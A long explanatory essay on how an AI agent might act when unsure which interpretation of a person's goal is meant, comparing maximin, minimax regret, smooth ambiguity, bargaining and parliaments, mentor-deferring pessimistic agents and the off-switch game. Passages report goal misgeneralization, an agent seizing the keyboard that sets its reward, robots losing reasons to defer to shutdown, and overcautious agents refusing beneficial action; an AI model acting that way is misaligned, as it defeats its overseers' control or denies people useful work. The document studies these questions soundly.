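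With a smaller set of distributions, the agent's credences affect its choice again. Suppose the agent considers every distribution that gives half its weight to the original credences of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and spreads the other half in any way. The lowest expected score for clearing is then 0.5 × 5.54 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.27, and for planting it is 0.5 × 2.90 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2.55. Even with α = 1, the agent clears the wood, and it would do so as long as it gave its credences a weight above about 15%. This is a large improvement on plain maximin, and it requires only that the agent have some confidence in its credences. But the designer now has to choose that weight as well as α.

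It is unclear how to choose α. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Thomas Strat suggested interpreting it as the decision maker's probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. In the forest example, this gives each action a different α, because the unfavourable case has a credence of 0.01 for clearing and 0.39 for planting. With those values, clearing is worth 5.93 and planting 2.98, close to their expected scores. So if the credences are good enough to set α, the agent may as well use them directly.

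The other approach would be to infer α from the forester's choices. But alpha-maxmin has a known indeterminacy, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes, and a simple bet shows how one can arise. Suppose a bet pays 1 if an event happens, and the event's probability lies between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w. The bet's value is then 0.5 − (2α − 1)w, which is 0.4 both when α = 1 and w = 0.1 and when α = 0.75 and w = 0.2. An observer who sees the forester trade such bets at 0.4 cannot tell whether she is very cautious about a little uncertainty or mildly cautious about a lot of it.

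### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005) keeps the credences but changes how scores are combined. The agent applies an increasing function φ to each score before averaging, so an action's value is Σᵢ pᵢ φ(sᵢ), where pᵢ is the credence in interpretation i and sᵢ is the action's score under it. In the paper, the sᵢ are expected utilities under different probability distributions, which interpretations replace here. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected score. If φ is concave, each extra point adds less than the one before, so a loss lowers an action's value more than an equal gain raises it. Armstrong's suggestion of adding the logarithms of different extensions of a value is a rule of this type.

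A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. To make the results easier to read, we can convert each action's value into the guaranteed number of points that the agent would consider equally good. Doing nothing is always worth 0 points.

| a | Clear dead wood | Plant fast-growing trees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.54 | 2.90 | Clear |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | −0.92 | Clear |
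| 1 | 3.46 | −7.06 | Clear |
| 3 | 0.54 | −7.69 | Clear |
| 10 | −0.54 | −7.91 | Do nothing |

The agent clears when a is below about 4.6 and does nothing when a is higher. As a grows, the sure scores approach the worst scores of −1 and −8. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maximin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

Making the soil interpretation 10,000 times less likely only triples the caution, a, needed for it to block clearing. With a credence in soil of one in 100, clearing's sure score is close to −1 + ln(100)/a when a is large, and the rule switches to doing nothing at a = ln(100), or about 4.6. With a credence of one in a million, it switches at a = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

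The agent also never has to stop completely if it can act on a small scale. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) shows that an investor who follows the smooth rule, unlike a maximin investor, has no range of prices at which she refuses to trade. The same is true of the forest agent if it can clear any fraction of the woodland and the scores grow in proportion to the area. For a very small area, φ is almost a straight line, so any action with a positive expected score is worth doing on some scale. Leaving planting aside, the agent clears the whole woodland if a is below about 0.97, and about 0.97/a of it otherwise. At a = 10, it clears about a tenth. A maximin agent that could only clear or do nothing would clear none of it.

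Klibanoff and colleagues separate ambiguity, which is a feature of a person's beliefs, from her attitude to it, which is a matter of taste. On this view, *a*, which measures that attitude, should come from the forester and not from the agent or its programmers. To narrow down her *a*, she could be asked to suppose that two interpretations are equally likely to be right, and that an action would lose 1 point on one and gain points on the other. If any gain would be large enough to make her accept, her *a* is below ln 2, or about 0.69, because above that value the loss outweighs every possible gain. With *a* below 0.69, the agent would clear the entire woodland. If it had to clear everything or nothing, it would refuse to clear only with an *a* above 4.6. At that level, no gain could make up for a 1% chance of losing a single point on soil, and few foresters would claim to be that averse to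 ambiguity.

Such answers would be hard to check against her actual decisions. *Ever since Ellsberg*, a study of behaviour in experiments, does not test the smooth model without assuming a particular form for φ, because this is difficult.

Changing the forest table one feature at a time shows what each rule depends on. In the table below, the agent must pick a single action. When the credence in soil drops to one in a million, the remaining credence goes to tree count.

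| Rule | Original table | 10 added to all soil scores | Concrete available | Soil credence of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Maximin | Do nothing | Clear | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret | Clear | Clear | Plant | Clear |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.9 | Do nothing | Clear | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Smooth, a = 5 | Do nothing | Clear | Do nothing | Clear |

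Only maximising expected score gives the same answer in every case, and it relies entirely on the credences. Alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule depend on the zero point, as maximin does, so they also need scores measured from some default. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the zero point, but it does depend on the list of options.

Manski argues that when no available option dominates the others, nobody can show that one of them is optimal. A planner can only say that her choice is reasonable by some stated criterion. He also points out that all these criteria assume a complete list of possibilities, so none protects the agent from an interpretation that nobody thought of.

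### Finding a minimax-regret policy

In the forest example, you can work out the regrets by hand. But an agent that acts over many steps has to choose a policy, which specifies an action for every situation it might face, and there are far too many policies to list. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study minimax regret over a finite set of possible environments, which may differ in how the world responds and in what earns reward. This includes the case where only the goal is uncertain. A computer can easily find the best policy for one known environment. But the researchers prove that finding the single fixed policy with the smallest worst-case regret across several environments is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large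 case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm, KAPS, divides up the possible policies and discards any group that cannot contain a policy better than the best found so far. KAPS proved its answer optimal substantially more often than earlier methods did.

They also consider preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them once the true environment is known. In all their tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to almost zero. In the forest example, an agent with only one plan ready has a maximum regret of 4. If it prepares both clearing and planting and then learns what the forester meant, it has no regret, because one of the two is best whichever interpretation is right. This works only if somebody reveals the right interpretation before the agent acts.

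### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule as a way of training agents. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the running example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, which the researchers call a proxy goal, and the two goals rarely lead to different behavior in training.

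In standard training, a program practises on randomly drawn mazes and tries to maximise its average reward. Theorem 1 assumes that training finds a policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small margin ε of the best possible. If the mazes that separate the two goals make up a share of training no larger than ε, a policy can meet this standard while pursuing the proxy goal perfectly. For example, ignoring the cheese in 1% of mazes lowers average reward by at most 0.01, which may be too small a difference for training to correct. The same policy can do very badly after training if most mazes then separate the goals.

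By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best possible reward, whatever mix of mazes it meets later. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so an ideal policy could act perfectly in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze. This doesn't carry over to the forest, where the agent cannot see which interpretation is right. The smallest possible worst-case regret there is 3.06, so a similar guarantee would be much weaker. The paper makes the same kind of adjustment for mazes that the agent can only partly observe.

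In practice, training approximates the rule with a second program, an adversary, which picks mazes where it estimates that the mouse's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with two such methods. One keeps a collection of high-regret mazes and replays them, and the other, called ACCEL, also edits them to make similar ones. The tests used three small grid worlds:

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that separate the goals |
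|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each agent on separating levels only. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods generally did better. All of them worked in Cheese in the Corner at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of standard training gave less protection than most regret-based methods gave in 200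 million.

The adversary needs a good estimate of regret, which depends on the highest reward a level offers. When the researchers calculated that reward exactly, ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried. A practical method has to estimate it, for instance from the agent's best result so far on that level. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL do worse than standard training. With only three chests in the level, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimates were too low and misled the adversary. In Cheese in the Corner, some trained mice also failed when the cheese was in certain positions. When training contained no separating levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

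An appendix to the paper replaces minimax regret with maximin, using an adversary that picks the levels where the mouse earns least. This failed to prevent misgeneralization, and the mice did not even learn to perform well on ordinary levels. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so it can't earn anything, which makes these mazes ideal for a maximin adversary. They made up around 80% of the levels it collected for most training mixes, compared with around 18% of ordinary generated mazes. A regret-based adversary gains nothing by picking them, because no policy could do better there and the regret is zero. A general theorem in the appendix shows that a maximin agent might earn no more in any level than the best it could earn in the worst one.

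This is good evidence that minimax regret gives up less than maximin when some cases are hopeless, but much weaker evidence about ambiguous goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is correct in the levels that separate the goals. When the cheese is away from the corner, the mouse is still rewarded for reaching the cheese, so the adversary only has to find such levels for the agent to learn the intended goal from the reward. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases, and they suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there. The forest agent already faces that uncertainty. When it considers planting, tree count and native species lead to different choices, and it has no reward signal to show which of them the forester meant.

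## Can rival interpretations bargain or vote instead of vetoing?

The forest agent could also treat its interpretations as parties to a negotiation. Each would have a weight equal to its credence, and the agent would do whatever they agreed on or voted for. Soil stability would then have a hundredth of the weight, so one might expect it to no longer be able to stop the agent.

The idea comes from moral philosophy, where it is meant for people unsure which moral theory is right. According to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an internal "Moral Parliament" in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the person does what the delegates decide. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replaced the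 delegates' debate with a formula from bargaining theory.

The mathematics of bargaining fits interpretations of a single goal better than it fits moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to assume that every moral theory gives numerical scores and handles ordinary risk by expected utility, which some don't. An interpretation meets both conditions because it is a utility function by definition.

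The motivation for bargaining is weaker for interpretations of one goal than for moral theories. Bargaining appeals to moral philosophers partly because it needs no common unit for comparing theories, but interpretations of one goal may have a common unit. The forester could say how many trees she would give up to save a native species, and bargaining would ignore her answer. She also meant something by "preserve the forest", so the agent can sometimes find out which interpretation is right. There seems to be little reason for the agent to compensate the ones she didn't mean.

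### The weighted Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that raises each gain to the power of the credence. The agent picks the option a that maximises

Πᵢ (Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

where dᵢ is the score of the disagreement point under interpretation i and pᵢ is the credence in that interpretation. Only options that leave no party worse off than the disagreement point are eligible.

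Suppose the disagreement point is doing nothing, and the agent plants with probability q and clears otherwise. The gains are 6 + 4q on tree count, 5 − 13q on native species and 3q − 1 on soil. All three are positive only if q is between 1/3 and 5/13 (about 0.385). Within that range, the product (6 + 4q)^0.60 × (5 − 13q)^0.39 × (3q − 1)^0.01 is largest at q ≈ 0.335, where the gains are about 7.34, 0.65 and 0.004.

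So the agent acts, with an expected score of 4.66. But it plants a third of the time to give the soil interpretation a gain of 0.004 points, whereas without that interpretation it would always clear. Lowering the credence in soil would hardly change this. Even at a credence of one in a million, the probability of planting would be just over 1/3, because anything lower would give soil a lower expected score than doing nothing. The effect disappears only when the credence is exactly zero, which is the kind of jump that Harsanyi objected to in maximin.

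Bargaining from the default therefore keeps the veto. The Nash product only selects among the lotteries that the agreement restriction already allows. If no lottery improves on the default under every interpretation, the product is never above zero and the agent has no reason to move. Maximin is also a bargaining rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the "egalitarian" solution, which maximises the smallest gain over the disagreement point. If that point is doing nothing, the egalitarian solution is the maximin lottery, which plants with probability 0.375.

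The Nash product does solve the problem of scale. Multiplying every soil score by 1,000 multiplies the product by 1,000^0.01, or about 1.07, for every lottery, so the lotteries' ranking stays the same. Adding 10 to every soil score also adds 10 to soil's score at the disagreement point, and the two cancel.

It also handles exact copies, which trimming could not. If the agent splits tree count into 100 identical variants, their exponents still add up to 0.60, so the product stays the same. But each variant that differs from the others adds a veto. Suppose the agent distinguishes two kinds of soil damage, each with a credence of 0.005, and planting scores 1.5 on one of them instead of 2. The agent would then have to plant with a probability above 0.4 to satisfy that variant and below 0.385 to satisfy native species. No lottery meets both conditions, so the agent does nothing.

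### Choosing the disagreement point

When people bargain, the facts usually determine what happens if they don't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so somebody has to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes a similar remark about systems of several learning agents, whose designers must specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

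Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates. One is doing nothing. Another is a random draw in which each theory decides with a probability equal to its credence. A third takes each theory's worst available score, either among all the options or only among those on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no alternative improves on for one party without harming another. This is what each gives in the forest:

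| Disagreement point | Its scores (tree count, native species, soil) | Probability of planting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0.335 | 4.66 |
| Random draw by credence | 8.44, −2.93, 0.83 | 0.61 | 3.93 |
| Worst scores, all options | 0, −8, −1 | 0.13 | 5.20 |
| Worst scores, Pareto frontier | 6, −8, −1 | 0.61 | 3.93 |

In the random draw, tree count (0.60) and soil (0.01) favor planting, and native species favors clearing. Bargaining can't change this split, because more planting would be worse for native species and less would be worse for the other two. So the agent stays at 0.61, although native species then scores 2.93 points below doing nothing. Dividing the woodland by credence gives the same split. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, similarly starts internal bargaining by giving each theory a share of the person's resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and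 Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting.

The last two rows differ only because doing nothing is not on the Pareto frontier. The maximin lottery beats it on every interpretation. The agent acts in both cases, but counting the option of doing nothing lowers the probability of planting from 0.61 to 0.13. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to prefer the Pareto frontier. In their example, a grant-maker receives a fourth application, for a useless and cruel experiment on rats, which shouldn't affect his choice among the other three.

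A party that loses little if bargaining fails has a strong position. Suppose a tree disease will wipe out the woodland unless the agent acts, so that doing nothing scores −1,000 on tree count, −1,000 on native species and −1 on soil. On the first two interpretations, clearing and planting both improve so much on −1,000 that the difference between them is relatively tiny. On the soil interpretation, planting gains 3 points and clearing gains nothing. The agent therefore plants for certain, because the soil interpretation decides the outcome despite having a credence of only 0.01.

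Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the exact condition for two theories and two options. Let theory 1 prefer option a by a margin of Δ₁, and theory 2 prefer option b by a margin of Δ₂. The Nash solution is b, with no randomising, if and only if

p₂/p₁ > [Δ₁ / (U₁(b) − d₁)] × [(U₂(b) − d₂) / Δ₂].

If d₁ is very low, the first fraction shrinks and even a tiny p₂ is enough. They consider the Nash approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected value, but not immune to it.

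If the parties could choose the disagreement point themselves, they would have a reason to make it bad for one another. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model Nash published in 1953, in which each player begins by choosing a threat. A designer who fixes the disagreement point in advance removes that stage but then has to defend the choice.

### Paying with a lottery ticket

Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum, Σᵢ pᵢ log(Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ). This is the smooth ambiguity rule with a logarithm as φ, and the logarithm falls without limit as any interpretation's gain, Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ, approaches zero. The rule makes the agent averse to risk between interpretations but indifferent to risk within them.

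Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who can't decide between a charity for poor people and one for animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. Splitting does well under the Nash approach, but so does a weighted coin toss for the whole sum. The two options come out equally good, yet few people who want to split would be just as happy to toss a coin.

Bargaining can give odd results in the forest example. Suppose the agent could again spray the slopes with concrete, for scores of −20, −20 and 20, and the disagreement point is doing nothing. The best bargain is now to clear with a probability of about 0.95 and spray concrete with a probability of about 0.05, with almost no planting. A small chance of concrete brings the soil interpretation's score back above zero with the least loss to the other two. The expected score falls from 4.66 to 4.30, and the agent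 ruins the woodland one time in twenty for an interpretation it considers 99% likely to be wrong.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to lotteries on other grounds. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution is to toss a coin, and it ranks the toss strictly above giving the item to either person. An expected-utility maximiser can't have that preference, because a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, and an average can't be higher than both. Peitler suggests the coin appeals to people because they like to be treated even-handedly, because it is the obvious way to break a tie, and because it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. The first reason doesn't apply to interpretations, which can't be slighted.

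Peitler's alternative rescales each party's scores so that the disagreement point is 0 and the party's best available option is 1, then maximises their sum, weighted if needed. It doesn't satisfy the full independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom. It also considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point for every party, so the soil interpretation's veto still constrains the forest agent. If the weights are credences and the disagreement point is doing nothing, the agent plants with probability 1/3, the lowest that veto allows.

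In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of maximising expected value, one that normalises the theories first. Their two main reasons were the attitude to lotteries and the question of how much the parties bargain over at once, which is also a difficulty for a parliament.

### A parliament for the forest

A 100-member parliament for the forest agent has 60 delegates for tree count, 39 for native species and one for soil. If the option with the most votes wins, the tree-count delegates can decide everything. Newberry and Ord suggest "proportional chances voting" instead, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The delegates negotiate before they vote, and can trade votes, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Because even a few votes change the odds, a majority has a reason to bargain with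 small groups.

With only the three original actions, the delegates can't improve on a 61–39 split, so the result is the random draw again. Suppose someone proposes planting a mixture of slow-growing trees, which scores 8.5 on tree count, 0 on native species and 1 on soil. All three scores beat the lottery's 8.44, −2.93 and 0.83, so all 100 delegates could agree to vote for it. But the deal would depend on the delegates keeping their word, because the tree-count delegates could raise their expected score to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 9.4 by voting for fast-growing trees instead. The compromise also has an expected score of 5.11, less than clearing would give.

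A lottery can occasionally pick an option with almost no support. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that the outcome will be drawn by lot, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. In the forest, if nobody proposes a compromise, the native-species delegates vote thinking they have a 39% chance, but the agent is certain to plant. Its expected score is 2.90, below every row of the table above. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would see through the deception in time, but say we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. That works for a thought experiment, but delegates built as programs that learn from results might find out.

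How interpretations are divided matters less here than under trimming, because delegates vote as individuals, so ten identical groups of nine count the same as one group of 90. Nearly identical groups can still split the vote. If half of the tree-count delegates favoured planting pines and half planting spruces, clearing would win by 39 votes to 30 unless the two halves coordinated.

Less attractively, small groups can also gain leverage from the harm their votes could do. If concrete is an option, the soil delegate can vote for it and create a 1% chance of disaster, which lowers tree count's expected score by 0.3 points compared with planting. The others would concede something to prevent that. The soil delegate would be voting sincerely, but another delegate could get a similar concession by threatening to vote for an option that scores badly even under its own interpretation.

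### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of their proposal. Suppose three interpretations with equal credence rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's choice depends on which pair it faces. An agent that takes decisions one at a time can end up with a sequence that is worse, on every interpretation, than another available sequence.

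Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the same weakness in Nash bargaining through Jenny, who divides her credence equally between two moral theories and has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The scores under the two theories are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
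| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both theories get an average of 0. If she bargains over both together, she lets two die and gives to extinction risk, and both theories get 9, because each gets its preferred option on the choice that matters more to it. An agent that maximises expected value makes the same choices whether it considers them separately or together, provided that, on each theory, the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other.

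So the parties should settle as much as possible in one agreement, which quickly becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have over a million combinations, before any mixing. Newberry and Ord call a single negotiation over every choice in a person's life intractable, and recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. They don't compute the agreement even for their own example, a dinner order with four theories and three dishes, but judge it "most plausible" that the delegates would settle on lentil curry.

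Knowing more about what each party values can also create room for agreement. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), two parties start by splitting a resource in half. They then discover it has two components. In the extreme case, one party values only the first component and the other only the second. The Nash solution then gives each party everything it values, which doubles both payoffs. If the forest agent learned that the native species live only on the valley floor, it could clear there and plant the ridge.

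### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built some of these ideas into learning programs. They tested the programs in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where one person is standing. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, while under deontology, as they modelled it, only the people harmed by the agent's own intervention count.

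In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with an equal budget of votes. At every step, the learners spend votes for or against each action, the program weights each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, not to Nash bargaining.

The theory with the higher credence won every time, no matter how many people were on the track. Both learners had come to spend their whole vote budget on the single decision, so they cast no more votes when the stakes were large than when they were small. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the learners began to save votes, and the stakes had some effect on the outcome.

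In a second test, the agent could push one large man in front of a trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing, but both ranked diverting second whenever more than two people were in danger. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert. It sometimes did when the learners were trained without knowing which theory they were up against, which suggests that tactical voting had been part of the problem.

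Their other method, variance voting, does not allow tactical voting. The program normalises each theory's scores by their spread, much as MacAskill and colleagues proposed, and adds them up, weighted by credence. The method was sensitive to stakes and found the compromise when the credences were close, but it failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" button that is never the best option under either theory. Pressing the button scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so adding it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more and reduces utilitarianism's influence on every other choice. If the trolley always threatened ten people, for example, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert it would rise from 0.5 to about 0.77. The button did not affect Nash voting.

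Ecoffet and Lehman often had trouble getting Nash voting to settle into a stable equilibrium. They also worried that a learner might steer the agent into situations where a rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes, but they didn't test this. Such steering would be a threat carried out through the agent's own behaviour.

These tests used tiny worlds with two theories and hand-written scores, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test with rival interpretations of a single goal. Some newer work on machine ethics has moved away from bargaining. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority and, when two rank equally, compares plans using arguments that can attack one another.

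*Accounting for Context* (2026) objects to fixing the credences in advance, because designers set them using simulated scenarios and the agent then acts in circumstances the simulations didn't cover. The paper proposes adjusting the credences on the spot, for example by trusting utilitarianism less when the agent lacks the resources to trace an action's distant consequences. This may make sense for moral theories, if a credence partly measures how well a theory guides action. In the forest example, though, a credence is the probability that the forester meant a particular thing, and the difficulty of measuring soil doesn't make it less likely that she meant the soil.

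## What does an agent lose by deferring to a person?

The forest agent could ask the forester what she meant instead of using a vote or bargain among its interpretations. Suppose she always answers with the best action for her goal, which is planting if she meant tree count or soil and clearing if she meant native species. The expected score is then 0.60 × 10 + 0.39 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 7.97, which is 2.43 points higher than the 5.54 for clearing without asking. The agent does worse by asking only if asking itself lowers the score by more than the answer raises it, or if a poor answer leads it to a worse action.

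### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that combines trimming by credence with maximin and adds a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, both of which its world models predict. Two models can predict that the woodland will look the same after clearing but predict different rewards, so different interpretations of a goal can be represented as different world models.

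The agent trims its list of models at level β, then finds each policy's lowest expected future reward under the remaining models, with later rewards discounted. The policy with the highest such figure is the agent's maximin policy, and that figure is the agent's pessimistic value, Y.

Next, the agent decides whether to call the mentor. It picks one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to its credences, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would earn in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for instance between 0 and 2. It hands the choice to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, which means that every policy might earn nothing from then on.

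To apply this to the forest, we can turn the scores into rewards by adding 10 and dividing by 20:

| Action | Tree count (0.60) | Native species (0.39) | Soil stability (0.01) | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clear dead wood | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Suppose the agent looks only at its next reward and is sure that the forester would clear. With β = 0.995 it keeps all three interpretations, so its maximin policy is to do nothing and Y is 0.50. If it draws tree count, X is 0.80, and the probability that Z is small enough for it to call her is 0.15. If it draws native species, that probability is 0.125, and if it draws soil, it never calls. Overall, it calls her about 14% of the time.

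On average, the agent does nothing about six times before it first calls the forester, and each time it gives up the 5.54 points that clearing is worth. It learns nothing from these idle steps, because doing nothing earns the same reward under every interpretation. When the forester clears the wood, the agent can tell which interpretation is right from whether the reward is 0.80, 0.75 or 0.45. But if nobody supplied that reward, the agent's credences would not change and it would keep calling her at the same rate.

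### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of calling the mentor tends to 0. As evidence accumulates, each wrong model either loses its credence or comes to predict the results of the agent's behaviour as well as the true model. The worst case over the remaining models therefore approaches the truth.

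Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, provided a computer can recognise it cheaply enough. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the agent's initial credence in the true model. The constant c comes from a second model, a pessimistic twin that matches the true one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. It is the agent's credence in the twin divided by its credence in the true model.

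Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change c. While the twin is on the agent's list, any policy that causes the event straight away has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore chooses another policy, or calls the mentor if every policy has a worst case of 0. The twin can drop off the list only if credence in it falls to 1 − β or below, and credence in the true model is then at most (1 − β)/c. The chance that credence in a true model ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k = c·w/(1 − β) gives the bound.

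If c = 0.001, w = 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, 1 − β must be 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 5 in 10 million. An agent this pessimistic would rule out clearing because of the soil interpretation, even at a credence of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should raise the agent's credence in the true model. If w rose to 0.5, 1 − β could be 25 in a million, but the person would have to do all the work until then.

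The theorem doesn't distinguish bad events from good ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be as reluctant to cause the first return of a lost bird as the first landslide. The theorem also implies that such an agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Suppose the agent has learned from a reward of 0.80 that the forester meant tree count. With only the three models in the table, it would now plant. But the theorem requires a longer list, which would include a model in which planting leads to zero reward forever. If the forester never plants, the agent would get no evidence against that model, so it would keep clearing, at a loss of 4 points each time.

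The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the things she sometimes does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so she averages 0.75. The agent must eventually match that average from every step onward, with later rewards discounted. Strictly alternating heads and tails falls slightly short, because just before a tails the better reward is one step away and so counts for less. In the long run, the agent therefore picks heads more than half the time, however high β is, and an observer would eventually become 99% sure that it wasn't tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether extreme pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it doesn't.

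These results require the true world model and the mentor's true policy to be among those the agent started with. True rewards must also stay above some positive floor, which ensures that Y equals 0 only finitely often. Without the floor, the agent might defer forever. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they do not show how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is tractable only with very simple classes of models.

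Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism protects against misreading the reward. The reward could be whatever number somebody types at a keyboard, or it could be how satisfied the operators are. An agent that maximises expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent would hold back, because seizing it scores badly on the second reading.

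### What permission is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person knows what she wants and chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the action looks good on average, the gain from waiting is the expected harm she would prevent.

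The forester would stop the agent from clearing only if she meant soil. This has a probability of 0.01 and stopping the agent would prevent a loss of 1 point, so asking permission to clear is worth 0.01 points. Asking permission to plant is worth 0.39 × 8 = 3.12 points more than planting without asking. An agent that defers whenever its interpretations conflict asks both questions, although the second is worth about 300 times as much as the first.

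The difference matters because questions take up people's time. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that they are free. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this among three assumptions that, if changed slightly, can remove the robot's reason to defer. The others are that the game is played only once and that the person is rational. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is.)

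*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates two penalties. The agent and the person incur the first whenever the agent asks, and the second only if the person investigates and decides on a correction herself. If she trusts the agent instead, the outcome is the same as if it had not asked, except that they still incur the first penalty. Asking permission to clear is worthwhile only if the two penalties total less than 0.01 points. A forester who received 100 such requests would find nothing wrong with about 99 of them. She might then stop checking, and the requests would take up her time without protecting anything.

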